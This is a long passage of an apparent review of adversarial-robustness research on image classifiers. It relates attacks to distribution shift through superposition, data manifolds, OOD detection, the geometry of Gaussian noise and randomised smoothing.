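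Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the last layer of a vision transformer that classifies images. They tested whether overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, but the two-dimensional network classified only 58.7 per cent of clean images correctly. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, had a similar effect without a narrow layer. Stronger penalties reduced the number of dimensions in effective use from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary. The low correlations in the less compressed networks suggest that overlap between classes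 in the last layer explains little of how attacks affect those networks, though concepts may still interfere in earlier layers.

Superposition partly fits both sides of the debate over whether adversarial examples are bugs or features. The patterns in the perturbation may be useful, which is how Gorton and Lewis explain why a new network can learn from attacked pictures. But Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same concept can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other concepts it overlaps with. Some attacks with a high ensemble score may therefore exploit a way of storing concepts that all the networks share, rather than a pattern that is fragile in the data. None of these experiments distinguishes between the two possibilities in an ordinary image classifier.

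### What the accounts predict about natural shifts

These accounts were developed to explain attacks, and their implications for natural shifts are mostly inferred. Bugs should matter least under natural shifts, because fog and new backgrounds are not aimed at one network's weights. If small crops and rotations undo most bugs, ordinary photographs should also seldom trigger them. Networks of different designs shared the failures on ImageNet-A, whereas bugs are specific to a single network. If this is right, a method that only removes bugs should do little to improve accuracy in fog.

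If the feature account is right, networks that rely less on fragile patterns should perform better under shifts that destroy those patterns. Mouton and colleagues found this on four of their five medical datasets, the exception being chest X-rays. For PathMNIST, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary test images from 88.6 to 76.1 per cent but raised it on corrupted ones from 24.9 to 45.8 per cent. However, adversarial training also reduces bugs and, in the toy networks, superposition, so the results don't show whether the improvement came from less reliance on fragile patterns, fewer bugs or less superposition.

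The superposition account's prediction for a shift depends on how many concepts the shift activates and whether their effects add up. In the example with 100 overlapping concepts, an attacker adds 0.5 to the reading for "cat" by pushing every concept in the harmful direction. If noise pushed each concept by the same amount but in a random direction, most of the effects would cancel, and the typical error would be about 0.05. Noise should therefore do some harm, but much less than an attack of the same size. A beach behind a cow differs from noise because it activates a familiar concept, sand, at full strength. A network that associates sand with camels would misclassify the cow even without interference.

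Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, come closest to testing this prediction. They compared ordinary internal representations of ImageNet pictures with two "monosemantic" versions, in which each unit responds to a single concept. Accuracy on clean pictures was almost the same, at 66.8 per cent for the ordinary version and 66.2 and 66.7 for the monosemantic ones. Both monosemantic versions did better on noisy pictures, and their advantage grew with the noise, as expected if interference makes noise more harmful. But one of the two methods leaves the network unchanged and only rewrites its output as a sparse list of concepts, so any interference in earlier layers remains. The improvement could also come from the sparse list dropping weak, noisy signals, which would help whether or not superposition made the noise more harmful.

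## Are adversarial examples themselves out-of-distribution inputs?

The simplest way to unite the two failures is to treat adversarial examples as OOD inputs. On this account, training determines a network's outputs only for images like those it was trained on, and its outputs for other images are more or less arbitrary. Fog and deliberate attacks would then both cause errors by making an image unlike the training images.

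Abbasi and Gagné (2018), in *Out-distribution Training Confers Robustness to Deep Neural Networks*, gave an early version of this account. They noted that a network trained on handwritten digits labels printed letters as digits with about 86 per cent confidence, and suggested that the same overconfidence makes attacks possible. To test this, they gave networks an extra class for "none of these" and trained it on unrelated natural pictures, without any attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, a one-step attack made for a different network fooled an ordinary network 47.6 per cent of the time and one with the extra class 24.5 per cent of the time. Some adversarial examples therefore resemble unfamiliar pictures, at least to this network. But one-step attacks are weak, and Abbasi and Gagné acknowledge that attacks with more steps can succeed more often.

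### The data manifold

If you set every pixel at random, you will almost certainly get static, so natural pictures must fill only a tiny part of pixel space. Researchers often assume that this part is a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, like a sheet of paper in a room. Moving along the surface turns one natural picture into another, such as the same face at a slightly different angle, while moving off it produces a picture that would not occur naturally.

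Nobody knows exactly where the manifold of photographs lies. Lenses and compression also alter photographs slightly, so it is hard to tell whether a small perturbation has moved a photograph off the manifold. The clearest experiments use artificial images, because the program that draws them defines the manifold.

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) generated images with a program that shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. The manifold was therefore known: it was the set of images the program could generate. They attacked a classifier with PGD, then searched the manifold for the image closest to each adversarial example, keeping the letter and font fixed. The closest image was almost always the original, so the attack had moved the image off the manifold in a nearly perpendicular direction.

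This is weaker evidence than it seems. The program's transformations have only six degrees of freedom, while each picture has 784 pixels. A random perturbation would on average have less than 1 per cent of its squared length along the manifold, so it would also leave at nearly a right angle. Almost any small perturbation leaves such a low-dimensional manifold, including the many harmless ones.

Stutz and colleagues also attacked the classifier without leaving the manifold, by changing the program's settings instead of the pixels. For datasets without such a program, they trained a generative network to approximate the manifold. These on-manifold attacks were harder to find and made meaningful changes, such as removing the collar from a pullover. As the number of training pictures rose from 250 to 40,000, test error and the success of on-manifold attacks fell together, while the success of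 pixel attacks hardly changed. On-manifold adversarial examples therefore behave like ordinary test errors, while pixel attacks seem to exploit a different weakness.

### A task with a known right answer

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built a task in which they could also calculate the true label of every picture on the manifold. Each 60-by-60-pixel picture shows a curve, and the classifier must decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws the curve from a list of numbers called latent variables. An on-manifold attack changes these numbers slightly, and the program then redraws the curve and recomputes the label. The attack succeeds only if the network misclassifies the new curve.

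They trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million pictures, about 55 times as many as ImageNet contains.

| Training | Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 98.75 |
| Standard | Best on-manifold attack | 94.8 |
| Standard | Pixel attack, ℓ2 budget 0.15 | 12.86 |
| With random noise added | Pixel attack, ℓ2 budget 0.15 | 92.84 |

The pixel attack was very hard to see, yet it caused errors on 87 per cent of the pictures. Restricting the attack to the manifold cut this to about 5 per cent. The two budgets are in different units, but the drop probably didn't occur just because the on-manifold budget was too small. Kindermans and Staats tried nine budgets, the largest 256 times the smallest, and the table shows the most damaging one. Larger changes to the latent variables more often changed the true label and could also make the curve easier to classify.

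The remaining errors also tended to be on pictures close to the true boundary between classes. Kindermans and Staats estimated how far each picture's latent variables had to move before its true label changed. Of the network's ordinary mistakes, 53 per cent were within the smallest distance they tested from the boundary, compared with 6 per cent of all pictures. Many of these mistakes were on curves that barely crossed or nearly did. Errors from on-manifold attacks were also closer to the boundary than typical pictures, though not as close as ordinary mistakes. Pixel attacks worked at any distance, including on curves with large, obvious loops.

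In another test, they enlarged the training region instead of restricting the attack. They added random noise to the training pictures, with an average ℓ2 length of about 4.8 (32 times the attack budget), so that attacked pictures fell well inside the region the network had trained on. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86 to 92.84 per cent, and the remaining errors were about as close to the true boundary as ordinary mistakes.

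These results are the best evidence that gaps in training coverage cause adversarial errors, but coverage cannot be the whole explanation. Even in networks trained with noise, PGD perturbations caused many more errors than random noise of the same length. Both kinds of image were equally likely under the noisy training distribution, so the direction of the perturbation still mattered.

Noise training may not scale to photographs either. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the height and width of the pictures, they also doubled the size of the allowed perturbation to keep the change per pixel the same. With noise training, accuracy under attack was 88.5 per cent, lower than at the original size even though clean accuracy had risen. The region around the manifold grows very quickly with the number of dimensions, so covering it takes more and more data. Kindermans and Staats also note that noise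 training had been much less effective on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Errors on the manifold itself

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) shows that an attack doesn't have to leave the data manifold. In its experiment, often called "Adversarial Spheres", a classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point is on. The spheres have radii of 1.0 and 1.3. The data manifold is exactly these two spheres, and points are drawn uniformly from each.

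They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. A version of PGD that returns the point to its own sphere after every step still found errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

A simpler network in the same study shows how such errors can stay hidden. It rotates the input, squares each coordinate zᵢ and answers "outer sphere" if

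$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2>1 .$$

The network is right everywhere only if every weight αᵢ is between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. At a random point on the inner sphere, the squared coordinates add up to 1 and are spread over all 500 dimensions, so their weighted sum is close to the average weight, and weights that are too high offset weights that are too low. But at a point on a single axis, the sum is just that axis's weight, so a weight of 1.2 gives the wrong answer. After the network was trained on a million points, more than 300 of its 500 weights were outside the correct range, yet it made no errors on 20 million random points.

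Gilmer and colleagues also proved that on this dataset, even a small error rate forces errors to be close to most points. If a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. To keep errors as far as possible from other points, a classifier would have to gather them in a cap around one pole. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so even a cap with a small share of the surface must reach almost that far. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 per cent gives a limit of about 0.10. Raising the limit to 0.23 would take an error rate of one in ten million. The three architectures they tested all came close to the limit for their error rates.

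These adversarial examples are not OOD inputs in the usual sense, because they are as probable as any other point on the sphere. They are still far from the training data. Among 10,000 points, which form about 50 million pairs, the closest two were 1.25 apart, so a new point is probably more than 1 away from even the nearest of the roughly 25 million training points on its sphere. "A region the training data never covered" can therefore mean a region where the distribution has no probability, or one where it has some but no training point is close. The spheres rule out only the first meaning as a general explanation.

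Kindermans and Staats object that people cannot see a 500-dimensional point as they can a photograph, so no change to it can count as imperceptible. Errors on the spheres are also not inevitable. With unlimited training data, the simpler network got every weight right, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that, after training on a modest number of points, makes almost no errors on the spheres, even under attack.

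Gilmer and colleagues also checked whether a similar limit could hold for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical error set that contains 1 per cent of the digits but whose average ℓ2 distance from the digits is 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a higher error rate, 1.4 per cent, but its estimated average distance was 5.0. So on MNIST, a low but non-zero error rate does not by itself force errors to be close to most digits.

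### Robust loss as loss under a shift

There is also an exact sense in which every attack is a distribution shift. Suppose an attacker perturbs every picture in a large test set within the budget ε. The altered pictures form a new distribution Q, and a classifier's average loss on Q is its loss under the attack. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that, under mild technical conditions,

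$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\sup_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x',y)\Big]=\sup_{W_\infty(\mathcal D,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

The left side is the robust loss that adversarial training minimises, where d measures the size of each change. On the right, the attacker chooses a whole distribution Q from a Wasserstein-∞ ball, which is the set of distributions made from 𝒟 by moving each picture at most ε without changing its label.

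The two sides are equal because they describe the same attack. Moving every picture to its worst allowed position produces a distribution in the ball, so the right side is at least as large as the left. Conversely, every distribution in the ball comes from moving pictures by at most ε, which cannot raise any picture's loss above its worst case, so the right side is no larger than the left. For instance, if an attacker can fool a classifier on three of four equally likely pictures, the robust error is 75 per cent. A test set of those three perturbed pictures and the fourth original also has an error of 75 per cent, and no other distribution in the ball has a higher error. Most of the proof shows that both sides of the equation are well defined.

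Adversarial robustness is therefore one kind of robustness to distribution shift. As *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) points out, adversarial training amounts to minimising the loss on the worst distribution in this ball. A network with 60 per cent robust accuracy would be at least 60 per cent accurate on any shifted test distribution inside the ball, whether or not an attacker produced it.

Most natural shifts are far outside the ball. In their survey, Karunanayake and colleagues place adversarial examples closest to the training data, with changes of style and domain further out. A foggy test set would be inside a ball of radius 8/255 only if nearly every foggy picture had a counterpart of the same class in the training distribution that differed by at most eight levels in every colour value. The counterpart could show a different scene, so a training set with plenty of fog might contain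 close enough matches. But thick fog can turn a black tyre mid-grey, a change of over 100 levels, and few clear photographs would be close to the result. A picture of a chair on its side would also lack a close counterpart if every chair in the training data were upright.

Enlarging the ball to include such pictures doesn't help, because at a budget of about 128/255 an attacker could turn every picture into the same flat grey, and no classifier could do better than guessing.

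Other Wasserstein balls limit the average movement instead of the largest. With the same ε, one picture in a hundred could move by 100ε if the rest didn't move. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) shows that such a ball contains the Wasserstein-∞ ball, so robustness to attacks is a weaker requirement than robustness to every distribution in the larger ball. The larger ball could include a distribution with occasional foggy pictures, but a classifier would also have to handle much worse distributions. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) notes that real shifts often don't point in the worst-case direction, and that preparing for the worst case can then reduce performance.

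### Do OOD detectors flag adversarial examples?

An OOD detector scores each picture and rejects those on the wrong side of a threshold. Developers mostly design detectors to catch objects from unknown classes. If adversarial examples were OOD inputs of the same sort, these detectors should reject them too.

Most OOD detectors do not reliably catch adversarial examples. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 detectors that work with an already trained classifier and rated only two as even partly robust to attacks on the classifier. Both measure how far the classifier's internal features for an image are from the typical features of each class. The standard benchmark for OOD detection, OpenOOD, leaves out adversarial examples, so a detector can score well on it without catching any.

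One plausible reason why out-of-distribution detectors miss adversarial examples is that an attack makes the image resemble a normal member of the wrong class inside the network. For example, the simplest detectors reject images that the classifier labels with low confidence, so an attack that raises the probability of "cat" to 99 per cent will pass, as a real photo of a cat would. This explanation would also fit the evidence that attacks add non-robust features of the target class.

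A detector based on a different network may do better. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) compares each picture with a set of text prompts in the internal representation of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. For two of the prompts, the similarity scores clearly separated clean pictures from attacked ones for most types of attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, were the hardest to detect.

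An attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool both it and the classifier. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector can't make defending against attacks much easier. Suppose a system accepts an original picture with the correct label, and for every change within ε either gives the correct label or rejects the picture. One can turn this system into a classifier that resists every change within ε/2. If the system accepts a perturbed picture, the classifier uses its label. Otherwise, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the perturbed picture for one that the system accepts, and uses that label. The search always succeeds because the original is within ε/2. Any picture it finds is within ε of the original, so the system's label for it is correct.

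The search is far too slow to be practical, but the proof is useful for checking published results. If a system handles 90 per cent of pictures correctly at 8/255, then a classifier with 90 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255 must exist. The best CIFAR-10 classifiers at the time reached about 79 per cent without extra data. Tramèr found that the results for 12 of 14 published detectors implied robustness far beyond that of the best known classifiers. Later attacks completely broke many of these detectors.

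### Attacks on OOD detectors

Attackers can also target the detection of ordinary OOD inputs, by making an unfamiliar object pass as familiar or a familiar one look unfamiliar. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) gives the example of a chimpanzee image shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has no chimpanzee class. The classifier had been trained to give low confidence on unfamiliar images, and it did so for the original image. It became overconfident after each colour value was changed by at most 0.01, or less than three levels out of 255.

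Their own training method calculates an upper limit on the network's confidence for all changes within the budget and then lowers that limit. For the chimpanzee, it guaranteed confidence below 22.7 per cent, where 10 per cent would mean complete uncertainty among the ten classes. Clean accuracy hardly fell, whereas guarantees of correct classification under attack usually reduce it considerably. The network has less to learn here because it only has to keep its confidence low near unfamiliar pictures, without finding the right label.

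Larger perturbation budgets are harder to defend against. In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) attacked both familiar and unfamiliar pictures with 1,000 steps of PGD. They measured the probability that a detector gives a random unfamiliar picture a higher OOD score than a random familiar one, which is 50 per cent for guessing. At 8/255, none of the earlier detectors they compared did better than guessing. Their own method trains the network so that small disturbances to its internal representation die out. It raised this probability under attack from 37.8 to 80.1 per cent with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and the similar dataset CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, and from 29.0 to 67.0 per cent with the datasets swapped. They also report that existing detectors are vulnerable to perturbations not chosen by an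 attacker, which is a concern wherever lighting and sensor noise vary.

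## Do errors in random noise already imply adversarial examples?

Suppose someone makes many copies of a photograph, adds fresh random noise to each, and finds that a network misclassifies 1 per cent of them. In 2019, Gilmer and colleagues argued that even this small error rate predicts an adversarial example very close to the original photograph. The argument holds exactly for linear classifiers and approximately for most, but not all, of the networks they tested.

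### The linear case

Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount to every colour value. Its standard deviation σ is the typical size of those amounts, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. A linear classifier has a flat decision boundary, so if the noise never changes the correct label, the error set around a correctly classified picture is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of the boundary.

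Let d be the distance from the picture to that boundary. The noise moves the picture in thousands of directions at once, but only movement straight towards the boundary matters. Along that one direction, the noise follows an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. The classifier gets a noisy copy wrong when this movement exceeds d, so its error rate is μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

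$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23 from the picture. The typical length of the noise is σ√n, where n is the number of colour values. For CIFAR-10 this is 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54, which is more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error. An attacker who spread a change of length 0.23 evenly over the picture would move each colour value by about one of its 256 levels, whereas the noise typically moves each value by about 25.

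This gap arises because each extra dimension makes the noise longer without bringing it closer to the boundary. An attacker can put the whole perturbation into the direction that leads to the boundary, while nearly all of the length of random noise lies in other directions. In three dimensions there would be no gap, since a typical noisy copy would be at a distance of 0.17 from the original, closer than the nearest error.

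Reducing the error rate increases the distance to the nearest error surprisingly little. Cutting the rate from 1 per cent to one in a million only raises the distance from 0.23 to 0.48. Gilmer and colleagues calculate that even in very strong noise, with σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the distance to exceed 5.

### The same geometry as good news

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* builds on earlier results. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) derived a relation between random noise and attacks for linear classifiers, and Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended it to curved boundaries in *Robustness of classifiers*. If the boundary is nearly flat, an image must move roughly √n times as far in a random direction to change the network's answer as it would moving straight to the nearest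 boundary point, where n is the number of input values. For a typical ImageNet input, with about 150,000 colour values, that is nearly 400 times as far.

Fawzi and colleagues also studied a mixture of noise and attack, in which the attacker receives m random directions and may choose the worst combination of them. The required distance then falls to about √(n/m) times the minimum, so an attacker with a random 1 per cent of the directions needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the shortest one that works. They tested this on four networks with 1,000 pictures each, for values of m from a quarter to a hundredth of n, and the average distances were within 10 per cent of the prediction. They also fooled a network with a barely visible pattern made of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016".

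Their proof requires a very flat boundary, especially for purely random noise. The curvature multiplied by the distance to the boundary must be at most about 0.2m/n, which is about one millionth for a single random direction (m = 1) on ImageNet. Curvature estimates from two-dimensional slices met this requirement only when m was about a thousandth of n, where the limit on curvature is much looser. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) provides more direct support for random noise, since its predictions for both kinds of noise were accurate for deep image classifiers.

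Fawzi and colleagues call this geometry a "blessing of dimensionality", because a network can resist random noise even when its boundary is very close. Gilmer and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same relation. Random noise usually reaches the boundary only when it is much longer than the distance to it, so a network that makes any measurable number of errors in moderate noise must have a very close boundary.

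### How well real networks fit

To test the formula, Gilmer and colleagues found, for each test picture, the noise level σ at which a network misclassified 1 per cent of the noisy copies. They then used PGD to search for the error nearest to the clean picture, at distance d. For a linear classifier, d would equal 2.33σ.

Most results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were close to this line, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on noisy images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues deviated the most, with its nearest errors farther away than its performance in noise predicted. Noise training and adversarial training each increased both the tolerable noise level and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training increased the noise level more and adversarial training increased the distance more.

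The fit looks somewhat closer in the plots than it is, because each point is the median of 50 images. PGD may also miss the nearest error. The search stopped at a distance of 1, so the plots can't show how far the most robust images deviate from the fit.

The formula fits some individual pictures very well. For one CIFAR-10 picture, the error rate was about 1.7 per cent at σ = 0.05. The formula predicts that the nearest error is 0.11 away, and PGD found one at 0.12. Gilmer and colleagues also averaged a large number of the noisy copies that the network had misclassified. A typical copy was about 2.8 from the original, but the average was only 0.33 away and the network still misclassified it. Averaging cancels the random movements that are unrelated to the boundary and keeps the movement towards it, which all the errors share. Random errors alone are thus enough to make an adversarial example,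 without computing a gradient.

Other pictures fit the half-space model poorly. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network classified 0.1 per cent of the noisy copies of a panda picture as a miniature poodle. Under the model, that rate implies a poodle error at a distance of 0.25. PGD found one at 0.19, but it also found an error of another class, "indri", at 0.024. If the indri region were a half-space, about 38 per cent of the noisy copies would fall inside it. Unless the network classified that many copies as indris, the region must be much narrower than a half-space. Adversarial bugs should cause such deviations, because an attacker can find a narrow pocket that random noise would almost never hit.

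### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

The half-space formula is only an approximation for real networks, but a theorem about Gaussian noise holds for any classifier. Take a picture x₀ and let μ be the share of its noisy copies that fall in the error set E. If μ is below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives

$$\operatorname*{median}_{x\sim\mathcal N(x_0,\sigma^2 I)} d(x,E)\;\le\;-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

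The right side is the same expression as before, and a half-space attains this limit exactly. Every other error set with the same error rate is at least as close to the typical noisy copy. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, at least half of the noisy copies must be within 0.23 of an error, whatever the network's design or training.

The theorem bounds the distance from the noisy copies to the nearest error, but not the distance from the clean picture. A classifier for CIFAR-10 pictures could, for example, be right everywhere within a distance of 5.71 of the clean picture and wrong everywhere beyond it. At σ = 0.1, about 1 per cent of the noisy copies would be misclassified. A typical noisy copy would be 5.54 from the clean picture and so only about 0.17 from an error, consistent with the theorem. The clean picture would be 5.71 from the nearest error, far beyond the usual attack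 budgets. Errors in noise therefore do not logically imply adversarial examples for clean pictures. That inference also depends on the observation that real boundaries look roughly flat.

Gilmer and colleagues measured how far noisy copies of pictures were from the nearest error in five networks, and found the distance close to the theoretical limit. A network near this limit cannot become much more robust around noisy pictures unless it makes fewer errors in noise. For half of the noisy copies at σ = 0.1 to be more than 0.5 from the nearest error, the error rate would have to be below about three in ten million. Adversarial training improved robustness around noisy CIFAR-10 pictures mainly by lowering the error rate in noise.

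Several theorems imply that clean pictures must also be close to errors or decision boundaries, but only if each class is spread widely enough through pixel space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this condition by shrinking high-resolution photographs to a range of sizes. They found that the share of pixel space that real classes occupy shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows, so the condition fails and one of the best-known bounds guarantees nothing. Yet attacks became easier at higher resolution. Dimension therefore matters for clean photographs too, but the study leaves open whether the reason is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

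### Where the half-space picture breaks down

The clearest exception is the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues built for handwritten digits. It resists small perturbations, but Gilmer and colleagues found that it does worse than an ordinary network under most kinds of noise.

| MNIST network | Clean accuracy (%) | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 (%) | Pepper noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
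| Standard training | 99.2 | 96.9 | 81.4 |
| Adversarial training | 98.4 | 78.2 | 27.5 |

The pixels of MNIST digits are nearly all black or white, so rounding them can protect a network from attack. If every value below 0.5 becomes black and every value above it becomes white, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 cannot flip a fully black or white pixel. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 is unbounded and would push about 5 per cent of the pixels, or 37 of the 784, past the threshold. Rounding makes the decision boundary far from flat, so the distance to the nearest error no longer predicts the error rate in noise.

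Adding noise to adversarial examples also suggests that the decision boundary near them is not always flat. If an adversarial example is just across a flat boundary, strong noise should leave about half of its noisy copies with the adversarial label. In experiments on MNIST, *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) found that the share of copies with that label fell quickly as the noise grew. The study concludes that adversarial examples for its more complicated networks appear to occupy sharp, cone-shaped regions, which small, heavily regularised networks seemed to lack.

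Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, mapped the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. They found the nearest boundary point, then the nearest in a direction at right angles to the first, and continued in this way for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly. With a single flat boundary, the search would have failed at the second step, because movement parallel to a plane never reaches it. In an ordinary network, the perturbations that reached the boundary were still hard to see in all 50 directions. The error set near a picture therefore has many nearby faces or a curved surface, and is not an isolated pocket or a single half-space.

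The formula may work as well as it does because it is not very sensitive to such differences. Suppose an image is the same distance from 50 flat boundaries at right angles to each other. With σ = 0.1 and a total error rate of 1 per cent, each boundary contributes an error rate of only about 0.02 per cent, which puts it at a distance of 0.35. The formula wrongly assumes a single half-space and gives 0.23, which is still roughly the right scale.

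This may also help explain why the adversarially trained network was above the line. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training makes the boundary distances more even across these directions and usually brings more classes close to a picture. It also flattens the boundary. A flatter boundary alone would bring a network closer to the linear prediction, so the adversarially trained network's deviation probably has more to do with the number of boundaries around the picture than with their curvature.

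### Noise as a check on defences

Many published defences appear to work only because they make the gradient useless. PGD then fails to find errors that are still there, so the measured robust accuracy is far too high. Measuring accuracy in random noise doesn't depend on gradients and takes little compute, so it is a useful independent check.

Gilmer and colleagues applied this check to a range of ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including compressing the picture, reducing its number of colour levels, removing noise from it, and resizing it at random. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so the same test would have given their developers good reason to doubt their results. The check is not conclusive, however, because the MNIST network does worse in noise and yet resists small attacks.

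Training on noisy pictures does not remove the errors either. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9 per cent of its noisy training pictures, but only 77.5 per cent of test pictures with the same noise. Adversarially trained networks have a similar gap between training and test pictures. The errors are also spread across many pictures. In a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40 per cent of the test pictures had an error rate of at least one in a thousand. For each of those pictures, the half-space formula predicts an error within a distance of 0.31.

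### Turning accuracy in noise into a guarantee

The same mathematics can also protect a classifier. In randomised smoothing, a program makes many noisy copies of a picture, runs a network f on each and returns the most common answer. This majority vote is a new classifier, g. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f gives the winning answer with probability p, where p is above one half, then no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

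$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer of g. If f is right on 99 per cent of the copies at σ = 0.1, the guaranteed radius is 0.23, the same number as before.

The proof asks how quickly an attacker could win over the vote. Moving the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The votes change fastest if f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. In that worst case, the share of correct votes is

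$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, accuracy under noise falls from 99 per cent to 91 per cent after a move of 0.1, to 63 per cent after 0.2, and to 50 per cent at 0.23. No other boundary with the same error rate lets an attacker reach 50 per cent with a smaller move.

For a linear f, the vote always agrees with f, so 0.23 is both the distance to the nearest error and the guaranteed radius. For a neural network, the two can be very different. The network may have an error at distance 0.01 from the picture while the guarantee for g still holds, because a narrow region of errors contains too few noisy copies to change the result of the vote. Good accuracy in noise therefore makes it possible to build a robust classifier, but does not show that the original network is robust.

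Cohen and colleagues had to train f on noisy pictures, because an ordinary network has not been trained on strong noise and may classify it badly. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier had a clean accuracy of 67 per cent and was guaranteed to be right on 49 per cent of pictures for every perturbation shorter than 0.5. For a radius of 3, the best classifier was guaranteed to be right on 12 per cent of pictures, and clean accuracy fell to 44 per cent. Since a program can only estimate p by sampling, each guarantee had up to a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong. Computing each guarantee took 100,000 noisy copies of the picture and 110 seconds.

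### Newer networks

*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) reports that even light Gaussian noise can cause vision models to misclassify images, so the premise of the argument still applied to the models it studied. It also reports that a model's design affects how well it handles noise. For example, layers that average neighbouring values do better than layers that keep only the largest one, because the averages are unbiased and vary less.

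*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison that tests whether robustness to noise and robustness to attacks improve together. It covers 229 models trained on seven datasets, with ten architectures including vision transformers. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise was uniform, so each colour value moved by a random amount up to the stated limit. The noise columns cover only pictures that the network classified correctly before noise was added.

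| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Still correct, noise up to 0.03 (%) | Still correct, noise up to 0.12 (%) | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 0.0 |
| With uniform noise | 94.17 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 46.34 |

Adversarial training helped against both noise and attacks, but noise training helped only against noise. The noise scores count only pictures that each network classifies correctly without noise, which favours the adversarially trained network because it gets more clean pictures wrong. After multiplying by clean accuracy to correct for this, the adversarially trained network is still more accurate in the stronger noise, with about 80 per cent of all pictures correct against 66 per cent for the noise-trained network, but less accurate in the weaker noise, with about 84 per cent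 against 93.

Under the half-space formula, the zero for noise training is compatible with a link between the two failures. Uniform noise with a limit of 0.03 has a standard deviation of 0.03/√3, or 0.017, along any one direction. An attacker who can change all 3,072 colour values by 0.03 can move the image an ℓ2 distance of 1.66, which is 96 standard deviations. A network could therefore make no errors on billions of noisy copies and still have a boundary well within the attacker's reach. The absence of errors at this noise level is almost no evidence of robustness to attacks, although frequent errors in noise are strong evidence of vulnerability.

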